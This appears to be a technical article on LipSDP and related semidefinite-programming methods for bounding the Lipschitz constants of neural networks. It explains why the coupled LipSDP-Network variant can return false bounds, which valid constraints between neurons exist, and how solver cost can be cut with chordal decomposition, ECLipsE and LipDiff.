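| Network | True constant | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5 | 0.93 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten ReLU neurons with weights 1 and ±1 | 0 to 5, depending on the biases | 5 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ + 0.1x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 0.1x₂) | 1.005 | 1.005 | 0.2 |
| Sample network from the code, ReLU without biases | 36.482 | 36.482 | 36.482 |

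In the four networks where the variants give different bounds, the output weights have mixed signs, so the neurons' contributions partly cancel. The couplings overstate this cancellation because they force neurons with similar input changes to have similar output changes.

### A precedent in control theory

Control theorists had met the same difficulty before 2019. They often study a feedback loop with one nonlinear component that doesn't change over time, so its inputs and outputs at two different moments give two points on the same curve. Zames–Falb multipliers use this fact to prove stability with less conservatism than a separate inequality for each moment would allow. Moments here correspond to neurons in LipSDP-Network.

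An incremental analysis compares two runs of the loop with each other instead of comparing one run with zero. The two runs generally pass through different parts of the curve at different moments, so their differences do not lie on one common curve. Miller (2025) warns in *Incremental Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-time Positive Luré Systems* that Zames–Falb-type multipliers may produce invalid certificates in this setting, citing Kulkarni and Safonov's 2001 conference paper, *Incremental positivity non-preservation by stability multipliers*.

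The ReLU values that Pauli and colleagues used illustrate the parallel. If (0, 1) and (−1.5, 0) are two signals with two time steps each, and the same ReLU acts at both steps, the coupled expression for their difference is still −3, so the inequality fails. The inequality holds for each signal measured from zero, because the expression is then 0 for both. For (0, 1), the inputs at the two steps differ by −1 and the outputs also differ by −1. For (−1.5, 0), the inputs differ by −1.5 and the outputs by 0.

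The reference list of the 2019 LipSDP paper does not include the work of Kulkarni and Safonov.

### Which 2019 results fall and which stand

The proofs of Theorem 1 (one hidden layer) and Theorem 2 (several hidden layers) in the 2019 paper both rely on Lemma 1. The paper states both theorems for every T in the enlarged set, and the example network shows that they are false in that form. Both hold if T is restricted to diagonal matrices with nonnegative entries, which is the correction Pauli and colleagues made. Allowing couplings only between neurons in the same layer would not fix the theorems, because all the counterexamples have a single hidden layer.

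Because the lemma is false, LipSDP-Network is not guaranteed to give an upper bound, and the claim that it is the most accurate variant is unsupported. The experiment on the network with 100 neurons still shows how computation time grows with the number of couplings, but not that accuracy improves, because a smaller number is an improvement only if it is still an upper bound.

The error does not affect LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer, because their matrices are diagonal. Their published timings and the comparison with other methods on networks trained on MNIST therefore remain valid. Splitting a deep network into parts and multiplying the parts' bounds still works, provided each part's bound comes from a diagonal T. The guarantee for classifiers also remains valid, since it holds for any valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

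Fazlyab and colleagues do not say which variant they used for their results on robust training methods or for their comparison of ReLU with leaky ReLU. If they used a diagonal T, the numbers in those experiments are upper bounds.

### The error after the correction

The correction did not reach everyone who worked on the method. In 2022, Xue and colleagues, three of whom had co-written the 2019 paper, built couplings into Chordal-LipSDP, which splits the large matrix inequality into smaller ones to save time. Its matrix T can couple neurons at most τ places apart in the list, where τ is an adjustable parameter. The program is LipSDP-Neuron when τ = 0, which makes T diagonal, and LipSDP-Network when τ is as large as possible.

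Xue and colleagues originally stated that every value of τ gives a valid description of the activations. They later added a footnote explaining that they had learned of the counterexample only after publication, and that in general only τ = 0 certifies a Lipschitz constant. The decomposition is still correct, since the split program returns the same number as the original one for every τ. For τ ≥ 1, however, that number may be a false bound.

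The bounds can be false even when only neighbouring neurons are coupled (τ = 1). The example network's two neurons are neighbours in the list, so τ = 1 lowers its bound from 2 to 1. The couplings that give the ten-neuron network a bound of 0 also join only neighbours, so it gets that bound with τ = 1.

The paper's experiments remain unchanged despite the footnote. Xue and colleagues tested random networks with widths from 10 to 50, depths from 5 to 50, and τ from 0 to 6. They report that the estimate "rapidly improves by at least an order of magnitude" as τ grows, and their abstract and conclusion present τ as a way to get tighter estimates with little extra computation. The LipSDP-Neuron bound may be loose for deep random networks, so some of the lower estimates could still lie above the true constants. But the method does not guarantee this, and readers who trust the abstract would choose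 a positive τ. The problem does not affect the speed comparisons for τ = 0.

The code is a more direct risk, because a user can get a false bound without reading any proof. In a November 2025 copy of the code's page, Fazlyab and colleagues still list LipSDP-Network as the most accurate method and give no warning. They also offer two reduced versions, LipSDP-Network-Rand, which uses a random selection of couplings, and LipSDP-Network-Dec-Vars, which lets the user set the number of decision variables. For a network with 50 hidden neurons trained on MNIST, they report bounds of 24.320 with 5 random couplings out of 1,225 and 24.365 with 5 decision variables. They give no LipSDP-Neuron result for the same weights, so a reader can't tell whether the couplings lowered the bound.

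Users of the code can avoid the problem by choosing `--form neuron` or `--form layer`, since the options `network`, `network-rand` and `network-dec-vars` all allow couplings. Anyone with an old result from these three options should run LipSDP-Neuron on the same weights. If the two numbers agree, the old one was a valid bound. If LipSDP-Neuron gives a larger number, the old result is unproven and the larger number should be used instead. A single pair of inputs can also disprove an old result, if the output changes between them by more than the supposed bound allows.

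Luo and colleagues' 2026 survey gives only the diagonal set of matrices, not the false formula. Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, incorporates the survey and does the same. Both credit the set to Lemma 1 of the 2019 paper, and their descriptions of LipSDP mention neither the couplings nor the counterexample. Xue and colleagues report that the claim has since been amended, but copies of the 2019 paper with the original lemma are still in circulation. A copy has the original lemma if its formula for T contains terms with eᵢ − eⱼ.

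## Constraints between neurons that are valid

LipSDP-Network fails because it assumes that neurons with the same activation respond alike to similar changes in their inputs. Other inequalities between the changes in different neurons are valid, and adding them to the matrix inequality can lower the bound while keeping it sound. They lower it by about 6 per cent in the examples below, but the number of conditions needed for the full set of valid inequalities grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

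### What a valid constraint can use

Each ReLU neuron has its own bias, and its input can start at any value, so changing the input by Δᵢ can change the output by any amount Δφᵢ between 0 and Δᵢ, regardless of the other neurons. An incremental constraint for a ReLU layer is therefore valid exactly when it holds for every combination of these changes.

Any activation with slopes in [0, 1] also keeps Δφᵢ between 0 and Δᵢ, so a constraint that is valid for ReLU is valid for tanh and for a layer that mixes such activations. No valid incremental constraint can therefore use the fact that the neurons share one activation, which LipSDP-Network was meant to do.

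The inequalities for the individual neurons already exclude every impossible change, so a valid constraint between neurons excludes nothing new. It can still tighten the bound, because the S-procedure loses information when it combines several inequalities, and another valid term can recover some of it.

### A case where coupling helps

Let v₁ and v₂ be vectors of length 1 in the plane, at an angle of 120°, and let

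f(x) = v₁ReLU(x) + v₂ReLU(x − 1).

The network's slope is v₁ for inputs between 0 and 1 and v₁ + v₂ for inputs above 1. Both slopes have length 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. If the input changes by a and the neurons' outputs change by b and c, the squared length of the change in the network's output is b² + c² − bc.

LipSDP-Neuron returns √(9/8) ≈ 1.06, with both multipliers equal to 3/4. No other diagonal T gives a smaller bound. To see why, take a = 1 and let (b, c) be (¾ + √3/4, ¾ − √3/4) ≈ (1.183, 0.317) or the same pair swapped. Each neuron's expression has opposite values in the two cases, so the activation terms average to zero for any multipliers. The squared output change is 9/8 in both cases, so M ⪯ 0 requires ρ ≥ 9/8.

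The following identity proves the exact bound:

a² − (b² + c² − bc) = b(a − b) + c(a − c) + (a − b)(a − c).

The first two terms on the right are the usual single-neuron terms, with multipliers ½. The third relates the two neurons and is nonnegative because a − b and a − c both lie between 0 and a, so they have the same sign.

### The pairwise inequality

In most networks the inputs of two neurons change by different amounts, possibly in opposite directions, and such a product can then be negative. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, proved an inequality that allows for this:

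(Δ₁ − Δ₂)² + 2Δφ₁Δφ₂ ≥ 0.

There are two cases.

1. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ have the same sign, or one of them is zero, then Δφ₁Δφ₂ ≥ 0 and neither term is negative.
2. If they have opposite signs, then |Δ₁ − Δ₂| = |Δ₁| + |Δ₂|. The square of this is at least 2|Δ₁||Δ₂|, which is at least 2|Δφ₁||Δφ₂|, so the first term outweighs the second.

The square of |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| is at least 4|Δ₁||Δ₂|, so the inequality also holds with 4 in place of 2. It fails for any number larger than 4 when Δ₁ = Δφ₁ = 1 and Δ₂ = Δφ₂ = −1.

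To use the inequality for a whole layer, give each pair of neurons a weight μᵢⱼ ≥ 0. Let N be the symmetric matrix with these weights off the diagonal and zeros on it, and let K be the diagonal matrix of N's row sums minus N. Adding the weighted pairwise inequalities to the single-neuron ones gives

(Δ, Δφ) (K  T; T  −2T + N) (Δ, Δφ)ᵀ ≥ 0,

where T is diagonal as before. For two neurons with weight μ, K is (μ −μ; −μ μ) and N is (0 μ; μ 0). The program remains a semidefinite program because the weights enter linearly.

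Since Δᵢ − Δφᵢ also lies between 0 and Δᵢ, it can replace Δφᵢ:

(Δ₁ − Δ₂)² + 2(Δ₁ − Δφ₁)(Δ₂ − Δφ₂) ≥ 0.

In the 120° example, both input changes equal a, so this expression is twice (a − b)(a − c), the term that lowers the bound to 1. The original form reduces to 2bc ≥ 0, which doesn't help because both (b, c) pairs above have bc = 3/8, so giving this constraint a positive weight would only raise the ρ they require.

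### The complete set

Vahedi Noori and colleagues also determined exactly which symmetric matrices Q define a valid incremental constraint for a layer of n ReLUs. Their proof goes through every pair of on/off patterns:

1. Take two input vectors for the layer. Each neuron is on or off at the first and on or off at the second, which gives four cases per neuron and 4ⁿ patterns for the layer.
2. Fix one pattern, and collect the absolute values of the neurons' inputs at both points in a vector y with 2n nonnegative entries. Within the pattern, Δ and Δφ depend linearly on y, so the constraint's expression equals yᵀPy for a matrix P that follows from Q and the pattern.
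3. Every nonnegative y occurs for some pair of inputs. The constraint therefore holds throughout the pattern exactly when yᵀPy ≥ 0 for all vectors y with nonnegative entries. A matrix P with this property is called copositive.

So Q is valid exactly when all 4ⁿ matrices P are copositive. For a single ReLU, the expression 2Δφ(Δ − Δφ) is zero if the neuron stays on or stays off. If its input goes from −p to q, with p and q nonnegative, then Δ = p + q and Δφ = q, so the expression equals 2pq. Here P = (0 1; 1 0), which is copositive even though it has the eigenvalue −1. For the false couplings of LipSDP-Network, P is not copositive in the patterns where one neuron stays on and another stays off.

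Most of the 4ⁿ conditions are redundant. A neuron that stays on or stays off produces the same changes as a switching neuron whose input is zero at one of the two points, so we only need to check the patterns in which every neuron switches. Exchanging the two inputs reverses the sign of every change but leaves a quadratic expression unchanged, so half of these patterns are enough. That leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ conditions, which is 2 instead of 16 for two neurons but still about 6 × 10²⁹ for a layer of 100.

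In a numerical example with a small ReLU network, Vahedi Noori and colleagues obtained these results:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Diagonal multipliers (LipSDP-Neuron) | 1.2528 |
| Diagonal multipliers with the pairwise family | 1.2528 |
| Complete set | 1.1817 |
| Lower bound from sampling | 1.1817 |

The complete set's bound matches the lower bound, so it is exact to the printed precision. LipSDP-Neuron's bound is 6 per cent too large. Some valid multipliers are therefore not diagonal. None of the improvement in this example came from the pairwise inequality.

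For one hidden layer, the complete set always brings the bound down to the formal Lipschitz constant F, the lowest value that any method ignoring the biases can guarantee for ReLU. Suppose W₀ is invertible. The expression

ρ‖W₀⁻¹Δ‖² − ‖W₁Δφ‖²

is nonnegative for all possible changes exactly when ρ ≥ F², so for ρ = F² it belongs to the complete set. Using it as the constraint makes M equal to zero, which proves the bound F. If W₀ is not invertible, its pseudo-inverse takes the place of W₀⁻¹, and a large penalty on the changes Δ that W₀ cannot produce brings the bound as close to F as we like.

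However, we can compute F without a semidefinite program. The spectral norm of W₁DW₀ is convex in D, so F is its largest value over the 2ⁿ diagonal matrices D with entries 0 or 1. We can compute all these norms for any network small enough for the complete set of constraints, so the complete set is more useful as a source of smaller families of valid constraints.

### Relaxations that a solver can handle

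There are many conditions, and each is hard to check. Deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so no efficient general test is known. A common substitute is to require P = S + R, where S is positive semidefinite and R has only nonnegative entries. Every such P is copositive, and a semidefinite program can search over S and R. *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers* (Ebihara, Waki and colleagues, 2022) applies this substitute to recurrent networks. The substitute only removes some valid constraints from the search, so the bound may be larger but is still valid.

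The substitution is exact for matrices up to size four. Two neurons give matrices P of size four, so a semidefinite program can optimise over all valid constraints for a pair of neurons. Three neurons give matrices of size six, for which the substitution can be inexact. The network used earlier to show the loss in the S-procedure is the 120° example with a third neuron v₃ReLU(x − 2), where v₃ has length 1 and is at 120° to both v₁ and v₂. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1, and LipSDP-Neuron again returns √(9/8).

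The relaxed conditions do not improve that bound. Suppose the input changes by 1 and the output changes b₁, b₂ and b₃ are 1.112, 0.5 and −0.112, in each of the six possible orders. Averaged over the six cases, every product of two of the quantities bᵢ and 1 − bᵢ is nonnegative, and therefore so is every relaxed constraint. The squared output change is 9/8 in each case, so ρ must again be at least 9/8.

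The exact bound follows from a relation among all three neurons. For an input change a, the difference between a² and the squared output change is

Σbᵢ(a − bᵢ) + E, where aE = (a − b₁)(a − b₂)(a − b₃) + b₁b₂b₃.

Every factor in the two triple products has the same sign as a or is zero, so E ≥ 0 and the bound is 1.

Larger networks need a compromise, such as imposing the conditions on small groups of neurons. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) does this to compute which outputs a network can reach. It describes the complete set for all hidden units as "computationally prohibitive" and instead uses blocks of neurons with relaxed copositivity conditions. Its constraints concern values, but grouping is also valid for changes because a sum of valid constraints is valid. A layer of 200 neurons has 19,900 pairs, each with two conditions of size four,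 and a user can include as many pairs as the solver can handle. If both neurons in each pair are in the same layer, the large matrix M keeps its block-tridiagonal pattern.

Recent work on Lipschitz bounds still mostly uses diagonal multipliers. For example, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses them specifically to avoid the counterexamples to LipSDP-Network. Two papers on ReLU feedback systems, *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) and *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026), develop constraints that link values at different time steps. The first of these leaves the use of the complete set for future work.

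### Constraints anchored at one input

Constraints that couple neurons through their shared activation function are valid if one of the two inputs is fixed. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) fix an input x₀ of a network with one hidden layer and bound how far the output can move when the input moves by at most ε from x₀. Since the output f(x₀) is a known constant, the constraints only have to describe the neurons' values at the other input, x.

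Let q be the vector of the neurons' inputs at x, p = ReLU(q) their outputs, and r = p − q. All entries of p and r are nonnegative, and pᵢrᵢ = 0 for every neuron, because either pᵢ or rᵢ is zero. The coupled expression from LipSDP-Network, written for values, becomes

(pᵢ − pⱼ)((qᵢ − qⱼ) − (pᵢ − pⱼ)) = pᵢrⱼ + pⱼrᵢ ≥ 0.

Ebihara and colleagues build their constraints from the vector (1, r, p) and any copositive matrix, plus positive or negative multiples of the equations pᵢrᵢ = 0. They prove that this family contains both the couplings of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas and the static Zames–Falb multipliers from control theory. In computations, they replace the copositive matrix with one that has only nonnegative entries. The biases enter through q, so the bound can account for which neurons are active near x₀.

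Constraints on values also describe the activation much more sharply than constraints on changes. The complete set for values has 2ⁿ copositivity conditions, one for each on/off pattern. Vahedi Noori and colleagues show that only ReLU and its mirror image, min(0, x), satisfy every constraint in this set, whereas every activation with slopes in [0, 1] satisfies the complete set for changes.

Ebihara and colleagues can sometimes prove that the bound is exact. Every semidefinite program has a dual program, whose solution is also a matrix. If that matrix has rank one, they can extract from it an input that attains the bound. For a random network with three inputs, six neurons and three outputs, and ε = 0.1, the bound was 0.1088. The extracted input lay 0.1 from x₀ and changed the output by 0.1088.

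An MNIST classifier with 500 hidden neurons was too large to treat directly. A neuron cannot switch between active and inactive within the ball if the absolute value of its input at x₀ is at least ε times the norm of its incoming weights. Replacing such neurons with zero or a linear function leaves the network unchanged inside the ball, and for ε = 0.1 only 26 of the 500 remained. The program then took 2,289 seconds and returned 0.1416, which is again exact by the rank test. The classifier's margin on that image allows an output change of up to 0.1485, so no change to the image with norm below 0.1 can alter the decision.

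The number 0.1416 is the largest distance between f(x₀) and f(x) for any x in the ball. Ebihara and colleagues call it a local Lipschitz constant, although it is not a slope. This distance is enough to certify a single image, but each new image needs a new program, whereas one LipSDP bound covers every image. For any two inputs in the ball other than x₀, the triangle inequality guarantees only that their outputs differ by at most 0.2832, however close together the inputs are.

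## What the solver costs and how to reduce it

LipSDP puts the whole network into one matrix inequality, and the time to solve it grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. An ordinary computer solves it in about a minute for a thousand hidden neurons but runs out of memory for fifty thousand. Several methods avoid the single large inequality, and some give almost the same bound as LipSDP.

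### What an interior-point solver does at each step

Let N be the number of rows of M (inputs plus hidden neurons) and p the number of unknowns. An interior-point solver moves through points where −M is positive definite. To stay there, it adds a barrier to the objective, a term that grows without limit as an eigenvalue of M rises towards zero. For slopes in [0, 1], a basic version minimises

κρ − log det(−M(ρ, T))

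for a series of increasing numbers κ.

For the single neuron f(x) = ReLU(x), −M is (ρ −t; −t 2t − 1), and setting the derivatives with respect to ρ and t to zero gives t = ρ and κ = (2ρ − 1)/(ρ² − ρ). The minimiser is ρ ≈ 2.62 at κ = 1, 1.11 at κ = 10 and 1.01 at κ = 100. As κ grows, it approaches the optimum ρ = 1 from inside the feasible set.

For each κ the solver takes one or more Newton steps:

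1. It computes G = (−M)⁻¹ at the current point, in about N³ operations.
2. It builds a p × p matrix of second derivatives. The entry for unknowns i and j is the trace of GFᵢGFⱼ, where Fᵢ is the matrix that multiplies unknown i in M.
3. It solves a linear system with this p × p matrix, in about p³ operations, to find the direction of the step.
4. It shortens the step if −M would stop being positive definite. Each trial length costs another N³ operations or so.

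A few dozen steps are usually enough, almost regardless of the network's size.

If the matrices Fᵢ were full, each of the p² entries in the second step would take N² operations. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, therefore put the total at N³ + p²N² operations. With l hidden layers of w neurons, N and p are both about lw, so LipSDP-Neuron takes about l⁴w⁴ operations. LipSDP-Layer has only l + 1 unknowns, so the N³ term dominates unless the network is much deeper than it is wide.

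But the matrices Fᵢ are mostly zeros. For slopes in [0, 1], the multiplier of neuron i appears only in that neuron's row and column of M. A solver that exploits this can compute three matrix products once, in about N³ operations, and then compute each entry from a few of their elements. This reduces the work per step to the order of N³ operations for both variants.

By either count, the solver's cost grows polynomially with depth, and doubling the depth multiplies the time by between 8 and 16. But Xu and Sivaranjani wrote in 2025 that the cost grows exponentially with depth.

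### Timings and memory

Fazlyab and colleagues published these times in 2019. They used MATLAB, the modelling toolbox CVX and the solver MOSEK on a 9-core CPU with 16 GB of memory.

| Network | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | 5.22 s | 2.85 s |
| 1 hidden layer of 1,500 neurons | 82.12 s | 58.61 s |
| 1 hidden layer of 3,000 neurons | 734.63 s | 473.25 s |
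| 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 20.33 s | 3.41 s |
| 100 hidden layers of 100 neurons, in five-layer pieces | 135.85 s | 40.39 s |
| 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons, in five-layer pieces | 707.56 s | 216.49 s |

Going from 1,500 to 3,000 neurons multiplied the solving time by 8.9 for LipSDP-Neuron and 8.1 for LipSDP-Layer. Cubic growth would multiply it by 8 and fourth-power growth by 16, so the measurements are closer to cubic growth. In Xu and Sivaranjani's 2024 laptop timings, LipSDP-Neuron took 89 seconds for 10 layers of 100 neurons and 789 seconds for 20 such layers, which is also 8.9 times as long.

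Memory grows with N². A full matrix of double-precision numbers takes 8N² bytes, which is 72 MB for 3,000 rows but 20 GB for 50,000. The 500-layer network in the table has 50,000 hidden neurons, so a 16 GB machine could not hold even one such matrix, and a solver needs several.

Modelling software can run out of memory on much smaller problems. In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs for Lipschitz Constant* (2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues ran out of memory on a 528 GB server with a matrix of 4,021 rows, using MOSEK and the Python package CVXPY. One copy of that matrix takes only 130 MB, and the 2019 experiments handled 3,000 neurons with 16 GB. The way the software set up the problem probably caused the failure, so another formulation is worth trying before giving up on the full program.

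If the first hidden layer has fewer neurons than the network has inputs, we can shrink the LipSDP problem without changing the optimal ρ. We factor W₀ as RQᵀ, where Q has orthonormal columns and R is square, and use R in place of W₀. This works because input changes perpendicular to the columns of Q do not affect any neuron. For 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the change cuts M from 984 rows to 300 and the work in the N³ steps by a factor of about 35.

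### Splitting the network

A user can cut a deep network into pieces, bound each one with LipSDP and multiply the results, because the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of its parts' constants. The time grows in proportion to the number of pieces, and the pieces can be solved in parallel. The code by Fazlyab and colleagues supports this with the options `--split`, `--split-size` and `--parallel`.

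At each cut, the bound loses information about how adjacent pieces interact, as the naive product bound does at every layer. Including the activation at the cut in either piece would not tighten the bound, because LipSDP must allow for the activation's slopes all being 1.

The code's sample network has three hidden layers. Its LipSDP-Neuron bound is 36.482 when the network is solved whole and 37.668, or 3.3 per cent higher, when it is split into pieces of two layers. This is a favourable case for splitting. All the weights are positive random numbers, so the vector each matrix stretches most has nearly equal entries, and the worst direction is almost the same for every piece. At the other extreme, splitting between W₀ = (3 0; 0 1) and W₁ = (1 0; 0 3) raises the bound from 3 to 9, because splitting at every layer gives the naive product bound.

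The losses from successive cuts also multiply. The 500-layer network had 99 cuts, and if each had loosened the bound by 3.3 per cent, the final bound would have been about 24 times too large. The loss was much smaller in Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on random networks. With 50 layers of 150 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron in five-layer pieces gave a bound 75.8 per cent as large as the naive product bound, and their own method without cuts gave 74.4 per cent.

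Narrow layers are the natural places to split the network. Splitting at a layer with a single neuron doesn't loosen the bound, because a single number can vary along only one dimension.

### Chordal decomposition

M is block-tridiagonal, so it has cross terms only between changes in neighbouring layers. Xue and colleagues use this to replace the large inequality with one small inequality for each pair of neighbouring layers.

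The network g(x) = ReLU(ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1)) shows how. Its certificate for the bound 2 was a matrix −M with four rows, for the change a in the input, the changes b and c in the first hidden layer and the change e in the second. The entry linking a and e is zero. The matrix is the sum of one block for (a, b, c) and one for (b, c, e):

(4 −2 −2; −2 1 1; −2 1 3) and (1 −1 −1; −1 1 1; −1 1 1).

Their quadratic forms are (2a − b − c)² + 2c² and (b − c − e)², so both are positive semidefinite. The blocks overlap in b and c, where −M has the entries (2 0; 0 4). These are the sum of (1 1; 1 3) from the first block and (1 −1; −1 1) from the second.

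If such a split exists, −M is positive semidefinite. The converse holds for matrices with a chordal pattern. The pattern is a graph with a point for each row and a line between two points if the corresponding entry may be nonzero. It is chordal if every loop of four or more points has a line joining two points that are not neighbours on the loop. Block-tridiagonal patterns are chordal, so a split exists whenever −M is positive semidefinite, and a solver can search for it together with the multipliers.

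Xue and colleagues claim that this method, called Chordal-LipSDP, has "zero accuracy loss" relative to LipSDP with the same matrix T. For diagonal T, the only sound setting, Chordal-LipSDP has exactly the same optimum as LipSDP-Neuron, so the gap between that optimum and the true Lipschitz constant is also the same.

Each overlap of w neurons adds w(w + 1)/2 unknowns, because the solver must also compute how to divide the overlap. For 50 hidden layers of 100 neurons, that adds about 247,000 unknowns to the 5,000 multipliers. The new unknowns connect only neighbouring blocks, so the linear system in each step is sparse, but solving for one overlap still takes on the order of w⁶ operations. The method therefore suits deep, narrow networks, and Xue and colleagues found the clearest gains over LipSDP beyond about 20 layers.

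### Layer-by-layer recursions

If the multipliers are already known, elimination finds a split without any search. For slopes in [0, 1], divide M and the multipliers by ρ, let Tₖ now stand for the scaled multipliers of hidden layer k, and apply the Schur complement to one layer after another:

S₀ = I,  Sₖ = 2Tₖ − TₖWₖ₋₁Sₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖ₋₁ᵀTₖ.

If every Sₖ is positive definite, the smallest ρ that these multipliers allow is the largest eigenvalue of WₗSₗ⁻¹Wₗᵀ. When the input changes by a vector of length 1, the change δₖ at layer k satisfies δₖᵀSₖδₖ ≤ 1. Each step thus uses an ellipsoid containing all possible changes at one layer to compute one for the next.

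The recursion is exact for given multipliers, which ECLipsE chooses one layer at a time, in order. At layer k it picks Tₖ by solving a small semidefinite program that minimizes the largest eigenvalue of WₖSₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ, so each choice takes into account only the next weight matrix. ECLipsE never revises an earlier choice, so its bound is valid but can be larger than LipSDP-Neuron's. With one hidden layer there is no earlier choice to revise, and the two bounds agree.

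ECLipsE-Fast uses a shared multiplier for each layer and needs no solver at all. If σ is the largest eigenvalue of Wₖ₋₁Sₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖ₋₁ᵀ, it sets Tₖ = I/σ. For ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1), the numbers are easy to follow:

- W₀W₀ᵀ = (4 2; 2 1) has largest eigenvalue 5, so T₁ = I/5.
- S₁ = (2/5)I − (1/25)(4 2; 2 1), and its inverse is (4.5 1; 1 3).
- W₁S₁⁻¹W₁ᵀ = 4.5 − 2 + 3 = 5.5, so the bound is √5.5 ≈ 2.35.

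LipSDP-Layer gives 2.08 for this network, and the naive product gives 3.16. For any network with one hidden layer, one input and one output, the same calculation shows that ECLipsE-Fast returns √((N̂² + B²)/2) and LipSDP-Layer returns the average (N̂ + B)/2, where N̂ is the naive upper bound and B is the naive lower bound.

The choice Tₖ = I/σ also limits how much ECLipsE-Fast can improve on the naive product bound. Sₖ is at most 2I/σ, so each hidden layer lowers the squared bound by a factor of at most 2. With l hidden layers, the result is therefore at least the naive bound divided by 2^(l/2), which is half the naive bound when l = 2.

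Xu and Sivaranjani timed the methods on random ReLU networks with 4 inputs and 1 output, using a 12-core laptop with 16 GB of memory. The table shows the times for networks with 100 neurons per layer. A dash means LipSDP exceeded the 15-minute limit.

| Layers | Naive | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.144 | 3.413 in 89 s | 3.414 in 18 s | 3.770 in 34 s | 3.779 in 0.02 s |
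| 20 | 0.346 | 0.276 in 789 s | 0.276 in 36 s | 0.310 in 210 s | 0.310 in 0.07 s |
| 50 | 46.466 | – | 33.261 in 102 s | – | 39.529 in 0.10 s |
| 100 | 95.263 | – | 57.734 in 189 s | – | 74.570 in 0.19 s |

Wherever LipSDP finished, ECLipsE was within about 1 per cent of LipSDP-Neuron, and ECLipsE-Fast within 1 per cent of LipSDP-Layer.

The running time of both recursions grows much faster with width than with depth. With l layers of w neurons, it scales roughly as lw⁴ for ECLipsE and lw³ for ECLipsE-Fast. For 50 layers, ECLipsE took 388 seconds at width 150 and 1,387 seconds at width 200, and it exceeded a 30-minute limit at width 300. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds at width 1,000, but its bound there was only 9 per cent below the naive product.

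The 2024 algorithms assume slopes in [0, 1]. They still give a valid bound for a leaky ReLU network, though they ignore the activation's positive lower slope. For a GELU network, the bound can be false. The 2025 successor, ECLipsE-Gen, accepts a separate slope interval for each neuron and can bound any run of consecutive layers or any selection of inputs and outputs. Its computation still grows linearly with depth, and it has a closed-form variant. Xu and Sivaranjani distribute it as a Python package, `eclipse-nn`. The versions with "Local" in their names give bounds that hold only inside a chosen ball of inputs.

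### First-order methods on an eigenvalue problem

Wang, Hu and their co-authors drop the barrier and the p × p system altogether. They move the matrix inequality into the objective as a penalty. In its simplest form, the new problem is to minimise

ρ + c · max(0, λmax(M(ρ, T))),

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue and c a fixed positive number. The only remaining constraints are that ρ and the multipliers are nonnegative, so an ordinary gradient method from machine learning can solve it.

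The minimum is a valid bound only if c is large enough. For f(x) = ReLU(x), the correct solution ρ = t = 1 has a largest eigenvalue of 0 and an objective of 1. With c = 1, the point ρ = 0, t = ½ has a largest eigenvalue of ½ and an objective of ½, so the minimum is below the true Lipschitz constant of 1. With c = 2, that point's objective rises to 1, and the correct solution is optimal.

In general, c is large enough if it is at least the squared length of the worst-case vector (δ₀, δ₁, …, δₗ) for an input change of length 1. That vector isn't known in advance, but the norms of the weights bound its length. For ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1), the neurons' outputs change by at most 2 and 1, so c = 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 is large enough. Wang and colleagues derive such a constant for networks of any depth and prove that the penalised problem has the same optimal bound as LipSDP. Their formula uses a matrix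 with one more row than M, and its optimal value is twice the Lipschitz bound.

With a safe c, the objective is an upper bound on the squared Lipschitz constant at every point, not only at the minimum. A user can therefore stop the solver at any time and take the square root of the objective as a bound on the Lipschitz constant. ρ alone is not always an upper bound on the squared constant.

A gradient step needs only an eigenvector v for the largest eigenvalue. If v contains a neuron's input change u and output change δ, the derivative of the eigenvalue with respect to the neuron's multiplier is 2δ(u − δ), the quadratic expression that the neuron's inequality requires to be nonnegative. When v violates the inequality, the derivative is negative, so the step raises the multiplier.

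The Lanczos algorithm approximates v by multiplying M with vectors, so the computer never has to store M as a full matrix. For 500 layers of 100 neurons, M has 2.5 billion entries, but only about 10 million are nonzero. Lanczos can underestimate the largest eigenvalue, and a bound needs an accurate value at the final point, so LipDiff, the implementation by Wang and colleagues, also includes an exact eigenvalue computation.

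They tested LipDiff on three image classifiers, bounding the score of a single class. LipDiff ran on GPUs and LipSDP on a CPU.

| Network | Rows | Naive | LipSDP | LipDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 in 55 s | 4.90 in 29 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 in 179 s |
| CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 in 2,777 s |

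The last run used 60 GB of memory. With exact eigenvalues at every step, LipDiff reached a bound of 13.08 on the second network in 559 seconds, but its bound on the third was still 18.52 when it hit the 10-hour limit. Wang and colleagues had to split AlexNet, a far larger image classifier from 2012, and multiply the bounds of the pieces. The resulting bound was 73 per cent below the naive product.

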